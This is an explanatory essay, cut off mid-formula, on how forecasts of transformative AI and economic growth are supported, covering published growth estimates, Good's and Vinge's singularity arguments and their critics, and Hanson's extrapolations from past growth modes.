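# What counts as evidence for forecasts of transformative AI: economics, technological history and assumed breakthroughs

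## The forecasts at issue and the kinds of evidence offered for them

Forecasts of transformative AI are estimates of when, and by how much, artificial intelligence will speed up economic and technological change. The idea goes back at least to the 1950s, but economists have published many numerical estimates only since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists fourteen published estimates of what AI will add to annual growth, most of them for roughly the next ten years. They range from 0.07 percentage points a year, from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, to 30, from GATE, a model built by the research group Epoch AI. Eleven of the fourteen fall between 0.1 and 3 points. An economy growing by 30% a year would be nearly fourteen times as large after a decade, compared with 22% larger at 2% a year.

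Part of this gap arises because the figures are not directly comparable. Acemoglu's figure is for total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. GATE's is the growth rate of world output by 2035 under the model's default settings, and its lead author, Ege Erdil, does not personally predict 30% annual growth in the United States over the next ten years. The next figure down, 18 points from Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, comes from a scenario in which machines can do every task within twenty years. The low end of the range is therefore roughly what its author expects, while the high end depends on certain assumptions.

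The forecasts would still differ enormously if they all used the same units, and differences in the data do not explain why. Four of the forecasts on Cunningham's list cite the same trend, a doubling about every six months in the computing power behind leading AI systems, but their estimates of how much AI will add to growth range from 1.5 to 18 points. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied their own reading of the research to the task-based formula Acemoglu had used and got 0.68 points a year, where Acemoglu got 0.07. The forecasts differ because they make different assumptions about what the data imply for the economy. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, identifies three of these assumptions: whether AI can move from easily checked tasks to work that depends heavily on context, such as nursing or teaching; whether regulation,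 liability and inertia will hold back its use; and whether it can take over research itself.

Economists also dispute whether forecasters disagree mainly about AI or mainly about economics. Cunningham has argued that they disagree mainly about AI, and would largely agree on the consequences if they assumed the same future AI. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* by surveying 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 forecasters with proven records and 401 members of the public. Respondents gave odds on slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast growth overall and within each scenario. Disagreement over the odds of the scenarios accounted for about 0.3% of the total spread in the economists' forecasts of growth to 2030, and disagreement over growth within a scenario accounted for about 16%. Nearly all the rest was each economist's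 own uncertainty.

That counts against Cunningham, though less strongly than the percentages alone would. Each scenario combined software and robotics, so economists who answered for "rapid progress" may have had different machines in mind, and the survey may have missed the people with the most extreme expectations. Still, in the rapid scenario AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and the median economist forecast growth of only 3.5% a year for the late 2040s under that scenario. In GATE, growth reaches 30% a year in a world that automates most of its work within two decades. Doubts about AI's capabilities can hardly explain the difference, since both forecasts assume very capable AI.

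### Terms

Transformative AI usually means AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky gave this definition in 2016 in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. He also gave more concrete tests. One is AI that can do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the jobs that made up most full-time employment in 2016. Another is AI that can fill every role of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition. Open Philanthropy later reported that most people who encountered the definition thought it meant something much smaller, on the scale of the "fourth industrial revolution" discussed at business conferences. On the six measures of human welfare and power that the foundation charted across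 recorded history, the change after the industrial revolution far exceeds that of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or either world war.

A *singularity* is a hypothesised period of technological change so fast that earlier rules of thumb stop working. Some writers use the word for the arrival of minds greater than human and others for a growth curve that shoots upward, so each use needs attribution. An *intelligence explosion* is a narrower idea, a feedback loop in which AI systems design better AI systems at an increasing pace. The statistician I. J. Good described it in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all such work could design still better machines. *Explosive growth* means world output growing by about 30% a year or more, roughly ten times the recent rate. At 30%, output would double in a little over two and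 a half years.

None of these guarantees the others. An intelligence explosion could in principle continue inside a laboratory for some time before it affected any economic statistic. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate the date when a capability first exists, the date when people use it widely, and the date when it measurably changes society. They point out that a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right.

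### Level, growth rate and acceleration

A claim that AI will "raise growth" can mean three things. A scenario from Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Korinek, which Cunningham summarises, illustrates the difference between the first two. Suppose productivity would grow by 1.5% a year without AI, doubling about every 47 years. Now suppose AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive, and cognitive work is 60% of the economy. Output ends up 18% higher. If AI has no further effect, it has raised the *level* of output, and growth then returns to 1.5% a year. The economy reaches every later level of output about eleven years earlier than it would have without AI.

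If AI also makes innovation permanently easier, the *growth rate* rises. In the same scenario, it rises by one percentage point to 2.5% a year. This permanently cuts the doubling time from 47 years to 28, and the lead over the old path widens every year.

*Acceleration* is a growth rate that keeps rising. AI Frontiers gives the example of 2% growth in the first year, 8% in the fifth and 25% in the tenth, which correspond to doubling times of 35 years, nine years and three. In the purest case the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy. An economy that took 20 years to double would then need ten years for the next doubling, five for the one after, and so on. Those intervals add up to 40 years, however many of them there are. In symbols,

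Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − t/40),

where Y₀ is output today and t is the time in years. The formula gives twice today's output at year 20, four times at year 30, eight times at year 35, and infinity at year 40. Growth of this kind is called hyperbolic. No economy can produce an infinite amount of anything, so the formula has to fail before its final date, and a forecaster who relies on it owes some account of when.

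Ten years of figures may not be enough to distinguish a one-time rise in the level of output from a permanent rise in its growth rate. An 18% rise in level, spread over a decade, adds about 1.7 points to growth in each of those years, as would a permanent 1.7-point rise in the growth rate. A table of "annual excess growth" can therefore include both kinds of forecast without distinguishing them. Totals and annual rates are also easy to confuse. AI Frontiers describes the gap between Acemoglu's 0.71% and Korinek's 18% as 25-fold, but the first is a ten-year total and the second an annual rate, so the ratio between the annual figures is about 250.

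### Grounds for a forecast

The simplest way to support a forecast is to extend a measured trend. This works as long as whatever drove the trend continues to do so, and it forecasts only the thing measured. In 2016, Karnofsky looked at projections of when affordable computers would match the processing power of a human brain and concluded that they might already have done so. That conclusion was very little help in predicting when AI would be able to do what brains do.

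A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster considers similar enough to count. Many of the economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed argued that AI will probably take decades to show up in productivity because electrification, cars and personal computers all did. Some added that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same survey. Karnofsky drew the opposite conclusion from a longer period, in which two epochal transitions fall within about 10,000 years and one of them within the last 300. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued at length about which reference class is the right one.

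Causal models based on established theory are more promising because they include a reason why the outcome should follow. GATE combines a model of how computing power turns into AI ability with a model of how automation raises output, and adds a standard theory of how research contributes to growth. The equations may be well established even if the numbers put into them have no established basis. Economists have decades of evidence on how factories substitute machines for workers, but much less on how an economy would substitute AI for nearly everyone. Such a model is therefore best read as a conditional forecast of how much growth would follow if its inputs were correct.

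Expert judgement can take in considerations that nobody knows how to model, but it is sensitive to how a question is framed. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Automation also requires that someone deploy the machines, but that difference seems too small to explain a 69-year gap. Karnofsky objected that most respondents to such surveys answer off the cuff. Karger and colleagues addressed this with a survey that took eight hours on average, though they concede that the historical data on the screen may have pulled the answers towards the past. Giving respondents more time also doesn't solve the problem that nobody has a track record at predicting transformative AI.

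Finally, a forecaster may assume that some breakthrough will occur. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts in that survey tended to expect AI to produce major scientific advances before 2030, large enough to outweigh every drag on the economy. Such an assumption is legitimate, but the conclusion can be no more certain than the assumption unless there is other support for it. The economists gave rapid AI progress a 14% chance on average. Someone who accepts that number and thinks explosive growth is impossible without rapid progress cannot give explosive growth more than a 14% chance, however strong the economic argument linking the two.

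### Outside views, inside views and prior odds

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky pointed out in the 1970s that people making predictions focus on the details of the case at hand and neglect the record of similar cases. Kahneman later illustrated this with his own team, which was writing a school curriculum on decision-making. Its members guessed that they would finish in eighteen to thirty months. Kahneman then asked the team's one curriculum expert how comparable teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years, yet minutes earlier the expert's own guess had been as hopeful as everyone else's. The team took eight more years to finish. In 1993, Kahneman and Dan Lovallo named the two ways of thinking the *inside view*, which forecasts a case from a causal account of its own details, and the *outside view*, which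 forecasts it from the record of similar past cases.

Karnofsky's 2016 forecast of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years rested mostly on an inside view. It came out of long discussions with three AI researchers about which technical problems remained, and Karnofsky gave those discussions more weight than surveys or trends. The economists who cite electrification take the outside view. That approach was sensible in the curriculum story because the team could look at similar teams. It is much less clear which cases are similar to a technology that might replace human labour altogether.

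Probability theory gives a way to combine the two views. It starts with a *prior*, the probability a claim should be given before the new evidence. Two great transitions in 10,000 years imply a probability of 0.4% for any given twenty-year period, and one in 300 years implies nearly 7%. Suppose the prior is 2%, which lies between them, and the new evidence is ten times more likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. Among 1,000 claims with this prior, 20 are true and 980 are false. If such evidence appears for half of the true claims and one in twenty of the false ones, it appears for 10 true claims and 49 false ones. A claim with this evidence therefore has a 10 in 59 chance of being true, or about 17%. That is more than eight times the prior, but the claim is still probably false.

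A second piece of evidence, equally strong and independent of the first, would bring the figure to about 67%, but independence is hard to achieve. Sarma and colleagues observe that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for human-level AI, and argue that agreement across independent methods strengthens the signal. It does, but by less than it would if the methods were fully independent, because survey respondents and market traders have watched the same AI systems come out.

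It also matters which forecast makes the evidence more likely. The average economist in Karger and colleagues' survey put the chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 at 61%, and the median forecast for growth was 2.5% a year. An impressive new AI system is about what someone with those beliefs would expect even if growth stayed ordinary, so it is weak evidence about growth even though it is strong evidence about AI.

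Four questions help in judging any such forecast: what data it starts from, how the data lead to the conclusion, which step is assumed, and what result would count against it. One example is the claim that AI will set off accelerating growth by automating research. The data are the long record of rising research effort and rising output. The mechanism is that computing power, unlike the number of human scientists, can expand as fast as people pay for it. The assumed step is that machine researchers will multiply faster than new ideas become harder to find. To test the claim, AI Frontiers proposes watching whether research output begins to rise with spending on computing power instead of with the number of researchers, using measures such as patents per dollar of research or the success rate of clinical trials. The claim would be weakened if those measures stayed flat for years while laboratories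 handed more and more of their research to machines.

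## Vernor Vinge's singularity forecast and its critics

Forecasters have been putting dates on when machines will accelerate progress by taking over research since the early 1960s. Good (1962) guessed 1978 in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) thought it more likely than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, before the end of the twentieth century. Since designing machines is one of these activities, he expected an intelligence explosion to follow.

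Good's conclusion doesn't follow from his definition alone. He compared the machine with any single person, but large teams design computers, and a machine could outdo each member of a team without outdoing the team. The conclusion also depends on how much better each new machine is than the last. Suppose the second machine is 50% better than the first, the third is 25% better than the second, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine improves on the one before it, but none reaches two and a half times the ability of the first. An explosion requires gains that don't shrink like this, and Good had no evidence about how large the gains would be.

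Good offered a guess about cost. He thought it "fairly probable" that, if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one. In the 1962 essay, the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's potential would cost many times more, and one with the infant Newton's potential only a small percentage more than that. Good allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but he doubted it. His description of the machine has aged much better than his dates. He expected a very large artificial neural network that would learn by positive and negative reinforcement and handle language with ease.

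### Vinge's forecast

Vernor Vinge, a San Diego State University mathematician and science fiction writer, revived the argument in March 1993 at a NASA-sponsored symposium. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Charles Platt, another writer, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years. To keep his own deadline from moving, Vinge added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

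Vinge defined the singularity as the point at which greater-than-human intelligence starts to drive progress and existing models of the world stop working. He described four ways to reach it: a superhuman computer, a large network that "wakes up" together with its users, a very close link between a person and a computer, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three depend largely on computer hardware, and Vinge based his predicted date largely on how steadily hardware had improved over several decades.

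That trend was real, but using it to predict a date required knowing how much hardware was needed. Vinge reported that experts had argued about this at a 1992 workshop. Most of them expected computers to match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, a range that contains Vinge's window. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. If hardware doubles every two years, the first gap closes by about 2012 and the second in about 2058.

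A machine as powerful as the brain would still need the right software to produce a mind. Vinge expected developing that software to be "a tricky process" with many false starts, so he thought intelligent machines would arrive only after hardware had moved well past the brain. He had no way to measure how long the software would take. He also assumed that a superior machine would follow shortly after one that equalled a human, which is another form of Good's guess about cost.

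Vinge used an analogy to predict how quickly change would come after machines surpassed human intelligence. Animals adapt mostly through natural selection, which tests solutions on living creatures. People can test solutions in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge reasoned that machines that run such simulations even faster should bring a comparable jump, and he wondered what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the first one appeared. He admitted that he had only analogies, and this one is a poor guide to timing. People were able to imagine and plan tens of thousands of years before their economies grew fast enough for anyone to notice within a lifetime.

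### The 1998 discussion

Five years later the economist Robin Hanson tried to get the idea examined properly by inviting 34 people to comment on it. Thirteen did, Hanson writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Vinge answered them, and a two-week open debate followed on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom complained that "the singularity" combined three separate claims: that progress will become almost vertical, that someone will create superintelligence, and that nobody can predict what comes afterward. Any of them might be true without the others. Bostrom thought the third was the weakest. The values of a superintelligence's builders may well shape what it does, which gives at least some grounds for prediction, and if nothing about the outcome were predictable, there would be no point in trying to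 improve it. Unpredictability is also hard to reconcile with Vinge's own forecast, since "everything changes within two months" is a prediction about what happens after the singularity.

Vinge conceded a good deal in his reply and kept only two claims: that a few more years of technical progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence, and that the progress it brought would be "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier progress. He now treated near-vertical growth as a plausible side effect, which he again supported by analogy with evolution. He had never meant that anything would become infinite.

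Hanson criticized the mechanism behind Vinge's forecast. Some readers, he wrote, imagined an engineer that works on making itself 1% smarter, then does the next 1% slightly faster. To illustrate, suppose the first step takes a month and every later step is equally hard. Each step then takes about 1% less time than the one before, so an unlimited number of steps fits into 101 months, and the engineer's intelligence reaches infinity in under eight and a half years. If each step is instead 1% harder than the last, every step takes a month and intelligence grows at a steady rate, doubling about every six years. If each step is 2% harder, growth keeps slowing. An intelligence explosion therefore depends on how quickly the problem gets harder, and Vinge had offered nothing on that question.

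The evidence available to Hanson suggested that problems get harder. Schools teach the most valuable ideas first, so the benefit of further schooling eventually falls. Factory workers improve quickly at a new task and then more slowly. Average IQ scores rose greatly over the twentieth century without accelerating, and computers made chip designers far more capable without making chips improve any faster. These cases show that smarter people do not always make faster progress, but they cannot rule out an intelligence explosion because none of them involves a mind redesigning itself.

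Hanson also found little support in growth economics for any simple link between growth rates and either intelligence or processor speed. A faster or cleverer computer lowers the cost of certain kinds of production, but a single fall in cost raises the level of output once and does not change the growth rate. Hanson conceded that growth may well speed up as the world economy gets larger, and he was fitting a model of past growth along those lines. But that process had been running for millennia, and machine intelligence that merely enlarged the economy would give no reason to expect faster growth than the historical pattern implied. On the email list, he added that progress had sped up enormously over the last hundred thousand years although human brains ran at the same speed, and that it had hardly sped up during the twentieth century although computers had become enormously faster.

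Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, replied that computers might have been too few and too weak to matter. He proposed comparing the total computing power of machines with that of human brains. If the trends continued, machines would provide most of the combined power within a few decades and would later have thousands or millions of times as much as humanity. If their problem-solving methods were as good as people's, they might raise the world's ability to solve problems by a similar factor.

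Finney's threshold explains why decades of faster computers could leave growth unchanged, but it also means that decades of flat growth cannot count against the theory. The theory is testable only if it gives a date or a level of computing power at which growth should respond, and the condition about methods as good as people's reintroduces the unsolved software problem. Hanson answered that even if Finney were right, the economy might double every two years or so, which did not seem fast enough for Vinge. That is still growth of about 41% a year, so a sceptic of Vinge's singularity could entertain growth well above the 30% that counts as explosive.

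Alexander Chislenko, another commentator, distrusted forecasts based on extrapolating trends. He noted that forecasters had once been impressed by population growth, which for a time seemed to follow a hyperbolic law. When it slowed, they turned to energy use, then to expansion into space, and then to computer memory and speed. He recalled working out with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. Chislenko considered a projection that didn't explain the mechanism only a mental exercise. In the case of hardware, he argued that a million times more speed and memory would only let someone who can simulate a small insect simulate many of them very fast.

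The population example comes from 1960, when Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted world population to a hyperbolic curve that reached infinity in 2026. That year is almost over, and population has not followed the curve, because birth rates fell as people became richer and their children survived. Vinge granted that people focus on whichever trend is currently steepest, but thought hardware deserved special attention because computing power is plausibly connected with intelligence, the thing being forecast. This is a fair reply to the giraffe example because it makes hardware relevant, but it doesn't show how much intelligence a given amount of hardware will produce.

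The philosopher Max More accepted that human-level AI would come, but doubted that it would quickly lead to superintelligence or that superintelligence would quickly transform the world. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". Human cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence, he argued, and they have not produced anything smarter. People can also partly match an AI's faster thinking by dividing the work among many of them. A superintelligence would still need money, have to wait for experiments to finish, and depend on slower people and organisations for physical work. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work around them.

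This objection is about how fast change would come and leaves open how large it would eventually be. More himself thought superintelligence might take years, decades or even centuries to develop, and he expected the world to change faster once it had. But the objection is a strong one against a transformation within a month, because it applies however clever the machine is. Vinge said he hoped for a slow transition, which would be much safer, and referred More back to the analogy with evolution.

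### When software fails to keep up

Vinge's best contribution to the debate was a description of how he might turn out to be wrong. He imagined an analyst in 2050 explaining why the singularity had never come, and gave the analyst a law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". (Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.) Under the Counterpoint, the most that software can achieve rises only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware:

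software effectiveness = k × log(hardware power),

where k is a constant. Each doubling of the hardware then adds the same fixed amount to what software can do. Going from one computer to two helps as much as going from a million to two million. In this world engineers keep attempting larger systems, the systems keep failing under their own complexity, and nothing ever wakes up. Vinge did not assert the law and pointed out that he hadn't defined "effectiveness". On the email list, though, he ranked a future in which nobody learns to manage software complexity as the second most likely of all, behind only a very sudden takeoff.

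He also named signs for distinguishing the two futures. If programming remained a kind of engineering, in which a program's behaviour was fully determined, he would bet on the Counterpoint. If engineers began getting results from very powerful hardware by unpredictable, biological methods, the singularity was probably coming, and in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described in terms borrowed from animals. Other signs of the singularity would be lasting technological unemployment and research groups no longer running short of scientists and engineers. The 1993 paper had already named a sign against it. Hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips.

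Hanson was still dissatisfied. He had thought Vinge held a specific theory, but now "singularity" seemed to mean little more than big changes once superhumans arrive. Most people, he argued, would accept that this will happen at some point in the next billion years. The radical claim was that it would happen within decades and then transform the world within a few years, and Hanson complained that Vinge neither included this in his concept nor defended it. The complaint is largely fair. Vinge did say what would count against his forecast, which is more than many forecasters do, but the symptoms he listed concern whether superhuman intelligence will arrive at all, not whether the changes that follow would take a month or a century.

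### Chalmers's restatement and Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Chalmers later restated the argument without relying on Vinge's dates or speed. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) traces the basic idea to Good and argues from three premises: there will be human-level AI, it will lead to AI beyond human level, and that will lead to AI as far beyond the cleverest human as the cleverest human is beyond a mouse. Each premise assumes that nothing, such as a disaster or a deliberate ban, prevents it. The timescales are loose, since "before long" can mean within centuries and "soon after" within decades. In a reply to 26 commentaries on the article, Chalmers describes a singularity as a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one.

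The third premise depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each machine can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. After 73 generations, the latest machine is a thousand times as intelligent as the first. This takes about six years if each generation takes a month, but nearly 150 years if each takes two years. The thesis therefore implies the growth that Good's argument left out, but not how fast it happens. Chalmers thought that challenging the thesis was perhaps the most promising way to resist the argument, and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators concentrated on it.

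The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. Thorstad asks why anyone should expect its intelligence to keep growing at an accelerating rate until it is thousands of times greater. David Chalmers had defended the singularity hypothesis by arguing that a fairly small difference in ability allowed Alan Turing to design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the very start of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that the same returns continue through many generations of AI. He also argues that the example confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent but did not design computers.

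These objections to the Turing example seem decisive, but they show only that the thesis is unsupported. Thorstad also offers evidence that it is false. New ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Keeping up Moore's law took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Growth also meets bottlenecks. If a computer program spends a tenth of its running time on a step that nobody can speed up, it can never run more than ten times as fast, however much the rest improves. New chip factories, mines and power stations take time to build. Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

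The chip figures are less damaging than they look. They matter most in Thorstad's reply to Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* puts the intelligence explosion into a formula:

rate of improvement = design effort / difficulty,

where difficulty is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Let a machine's design effort be proportional to its intelligence, I. If difficulty stays constant, the rate of improvement is proportional to I and growth is exponential. If difficulty falls in proportion to 1/I, the rate is proportional to I² and growth is hyperbolic. With Bostrom's numbers it reaches infinity in 18 months. Bostrom took the falling difficulty from Moore's law, assuming that a constant effort had kept computers doubling in capacity. Thorstad replies that the effort was anything but constant, and concludes that difficulty has been rising.

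Each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip has come to require more research effort. But Bostrom's formula measures effort per unit, and while research effort rose eighteenfold, the number of transistors on a chip rose more than a millionfold, so the effort behind each additional transistor fell steeply. For hardware, correcting Bostrom's mistake therefore changes his model only a little. Thorstad's case has to rest on the other objection, that transistors are not intelligence. The best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains in performance. This argument is very close to Murphy's Counterpoint, but it now has data to support it.

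Even so, whether progress is "linear" depends on the unit. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, where every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a program that gains rating at a steady pace improves its odds against a fixed opponent exponentially. Nobody has shown which unit tracks the ability to design better AI. More computing power can also run more copies of a system without making any of them smarter, much as a laboratory can hire more researchers. Whether the extra copies would outweigh the growing difficulty of research depends on the returns to research, for which economists have a formula. None of this answers the objection from bottlenecks, which, like More's, mainly challenges the predicted speed of change.

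*Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to recent philosophical criticisms, separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one and defends both. It argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, has better arguments for it and faces less compelling objections. It supports the strong version with evidence from machine learning and a mathematical model of the conditions under which rapid growth would occur. The division is sensible because Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence fits a claim of thousandfold growth within months much better than it fits Chalmers's claim about decades. A thousandfold rise over twenty years needs only a doubling every two years, which still requires an argument, but a much less extraordinary one.

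### The forecast in December 2026

Good's dates have failed. Vinge's thirty years ended in 2023, but whether his forecast failed depends on how one reads "the technological means". His window for the arrival of superhuman AI is open until 2030. AI now outperforms experts on some very hard problems, particularly in mathematics, but no publicly known system far surpasses people at everything. A forecaster in 1993 who expected nothing of the kind before 2100 would look much worse than Vinge. Still, the hardware estimates available to him allowed dates half a century apart, and there was no estimate for the software, so if superhuman AI arrives by 2030, his forecast will have been correct but based on little evidence.

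Vinge's 1998 account of the mechanism has proved more accurate than his 1993 one. Neural networks, which engineers train instead of programming step by step, began to beat hand-built methods at recognising images in 2012, within the ten to fifteen years he had allowed for a turn to biological methods. He had named a levelling-off of chips in the early 2000s as a warning sign, but transistor counts, at least, kept rising. Murphy's Counterpoint no longer supports a gloomy conclusion. Even if performance rises only with the logarithm of computing power, steady doubling of computing power produces steady progress, which has carried AI well beyond what "software engineering" could do. The mechanism also depends on feedback, and the loop Good described now exists in part, because AI systems do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. That doesn't yet establish that each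 round of improvement makes the next one larger or quicker, which an explosion requires.

Vinge's claim about speed remains untested because it concerns the months after a superhuman intelligence first exists. Progress toward that point has looked more like the surge More described. AI has improved rapidly over years, through a series of systems that people could observe and measure, and world economic growth remains far below 30% a year. If a clearly superhuman system appears and the economy still takes decades to change, More will have been right about the aftermath even if Vinge was right about the date.

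## Predicting the next economic speed-up from past ones

While Hanson was criticising Vinge for having no account of growth, he was building his own forecast from economic history. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) divides the history of the world economy into a few long eras of steady growth, each more than a hundred times faster than the one before. It concludes that if the pattern continued, the economy might be doubling every two weeks or so within a century. The forecast does not depend on any account of intelligence.

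### Hanson's growth modes

Nobody measured world output before modern times, so economists have to reconstruct it. In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, Brad De Long (1998) multiplied estimates of population by estimates of output per person. For the distant past, he inferred output per person from population growth, using a relationship between the two that holds at low incomes. The May 2000 revision of Hanson's paper uses De Long's series but replaces the figures before 10,000 BC with two newer population estimates of about ten thousand people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC, giving 54 data points in total. Because most people lived close to subsistence until about 1800, the early output figures largely reflect population size.

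Hanson's simplest model adds several exponential terms together:

Y(t) = c₁·2^(t/d₁) + c₂·2^(t/d₂) + …

Each term has its own doubling time d and starting size c. A fast-growing term that starts tiny has no visible effect for a very long time, then overtakes the others. Four terms with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years fit the series with an average error of 1.8%. The 58-year term doesn't correspond to any obvious era and seems only to smooth the transition from farming to industry.

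Hanson therefore preferred a version in which each transition can be sharp or gradual. It combines an old mode x and a new mode y as

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

With a = 1 this is ordinary addition. If a is very large, output equals whichever mode is bigger, so growth switches abruptly. If a is close to zero, the switch is very slow. Economists call this a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) form and use it to describe how easily one thing replaces another. Three modes joined in this way fit slightly better than the four-term sum, with an average error of 1.7%. In this fit, the industrial transition is very gradual and the farming transition is sharp, which makes sense because farmers and hunters competed for the same land.

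| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 152 (over growth in animal brains) |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144 |

The last row gives a doubling time of 6.3 years, but the world economy was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. The figures differ because the industrial transition in this fit is so slow that it reaches its midpoint only in 2020, and growth keeps rising afterwards until it reaches the faster rate.

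The extrapolation divides industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by the size of a past speed-up. If the next mode is 144 times faster than industry, its economy would double every 16 days; if it is 246 times faster, every nine days or so. Hanson also used a third case from before the human economy. The largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, and the hunting economy grew 152 times faster than that. Applying the same ratio to industry gives a doubling time of 15 days. An economy that doubled every 16 days would grow more than seven-million-fold in a year. Hanson called the result "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

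Applying the same procedure to the other fit, the four-term sum, gives a much less precise forecast, with possible doubling times of 18 days, five weeks, one year and four years. An economy that doubles in four years grows by 19% a year, which is below the threshold for explosive growth. The average errors of the two fits differ by a tenth of a percentage point, so the historical data give little reason to choose between two weeks and four years.

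### When the next mode would arrive

To estimate when the next growth mode would begin, Hanson assumed that output grows by a similar factor in every era. In the CES fit, output had doubled 8.9 times because of hunting, 7.6 times because of farming and already 9.2 times because of industry. Matching the farming count gives a date of 1976 for the next mode, and matching the hunting count gives 1996, both in the past when he published the revision. Brain size doubled about 16 times, and matching that count gives 2072. A slightly different way of counting doublings gives 2067, 2075 or 2120.

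His other forecasts from the period vary just as much. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, derived two modes of growth from the supply of investment. In the slow mode, people's impatience to consume limits investment. In the fast mode, returns are so high that only the world's total wealth limits it. He put the fast mode about a century and a half away. In the same month, June 1998, Hanson (1998), in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, told a mailing list that history pointed to a faster mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. The two dates are a century apart because they come from different models, and neither had a record of predicting transitions.

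In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Hanson described the next transition as either "overdue" or due around 2075. He expected growth to speed up by a factor of 60 to 250, so that an economy then doubling every 15 years would double in "a week to a month". The arithmetic doesn't quite work, because 15 years divided by those factors is about three weeks to three months. The published range fits the 6.3-year doubling time in the CES model much better, although the world economy had never grown that fast.

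### Continuous acceleration

The same history can also be read as one long acceleration in which the farming and industrial revolutions are only bumps. On this view the growth rate g depends on the size of the economy:

g = s·Y^B,

where s is a constant and B measures how strongly size affects growth. If B is zero, growth is steady. If B is 0.5, an economy four times as large grows twice as fast.

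Any B above zero makes growth hyperbolic, and the date at which output becomes infinite follows from B and today's growth rate. Consider the quantity Y^(−B), which shrinks as the economy grows. Its rate of change is

d(Y^(−B))/dt = −B·Y^(−B)·g = −B·s.

The right-hand side is constant, so Y^(−B) falls in a straight line and must eventually reach zero, at which point Y is infinite. It starts at Y₀^(−B) and falls by B·s a year. The time left is therefore

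Y₀^(−B) / (B·s) = 1 / (B·g₀) years,

where g₀ is today's growth rate. With growth of 3% a year and B = 0.5, that is 1/0.015, or about 67 years. If growth is only half as fast today, the wait is twice as long.

For their 1960 population curve, von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted 24 estimates, from the time of Christ to 1958, and got

N = 179 billion / (years left)^0.99,

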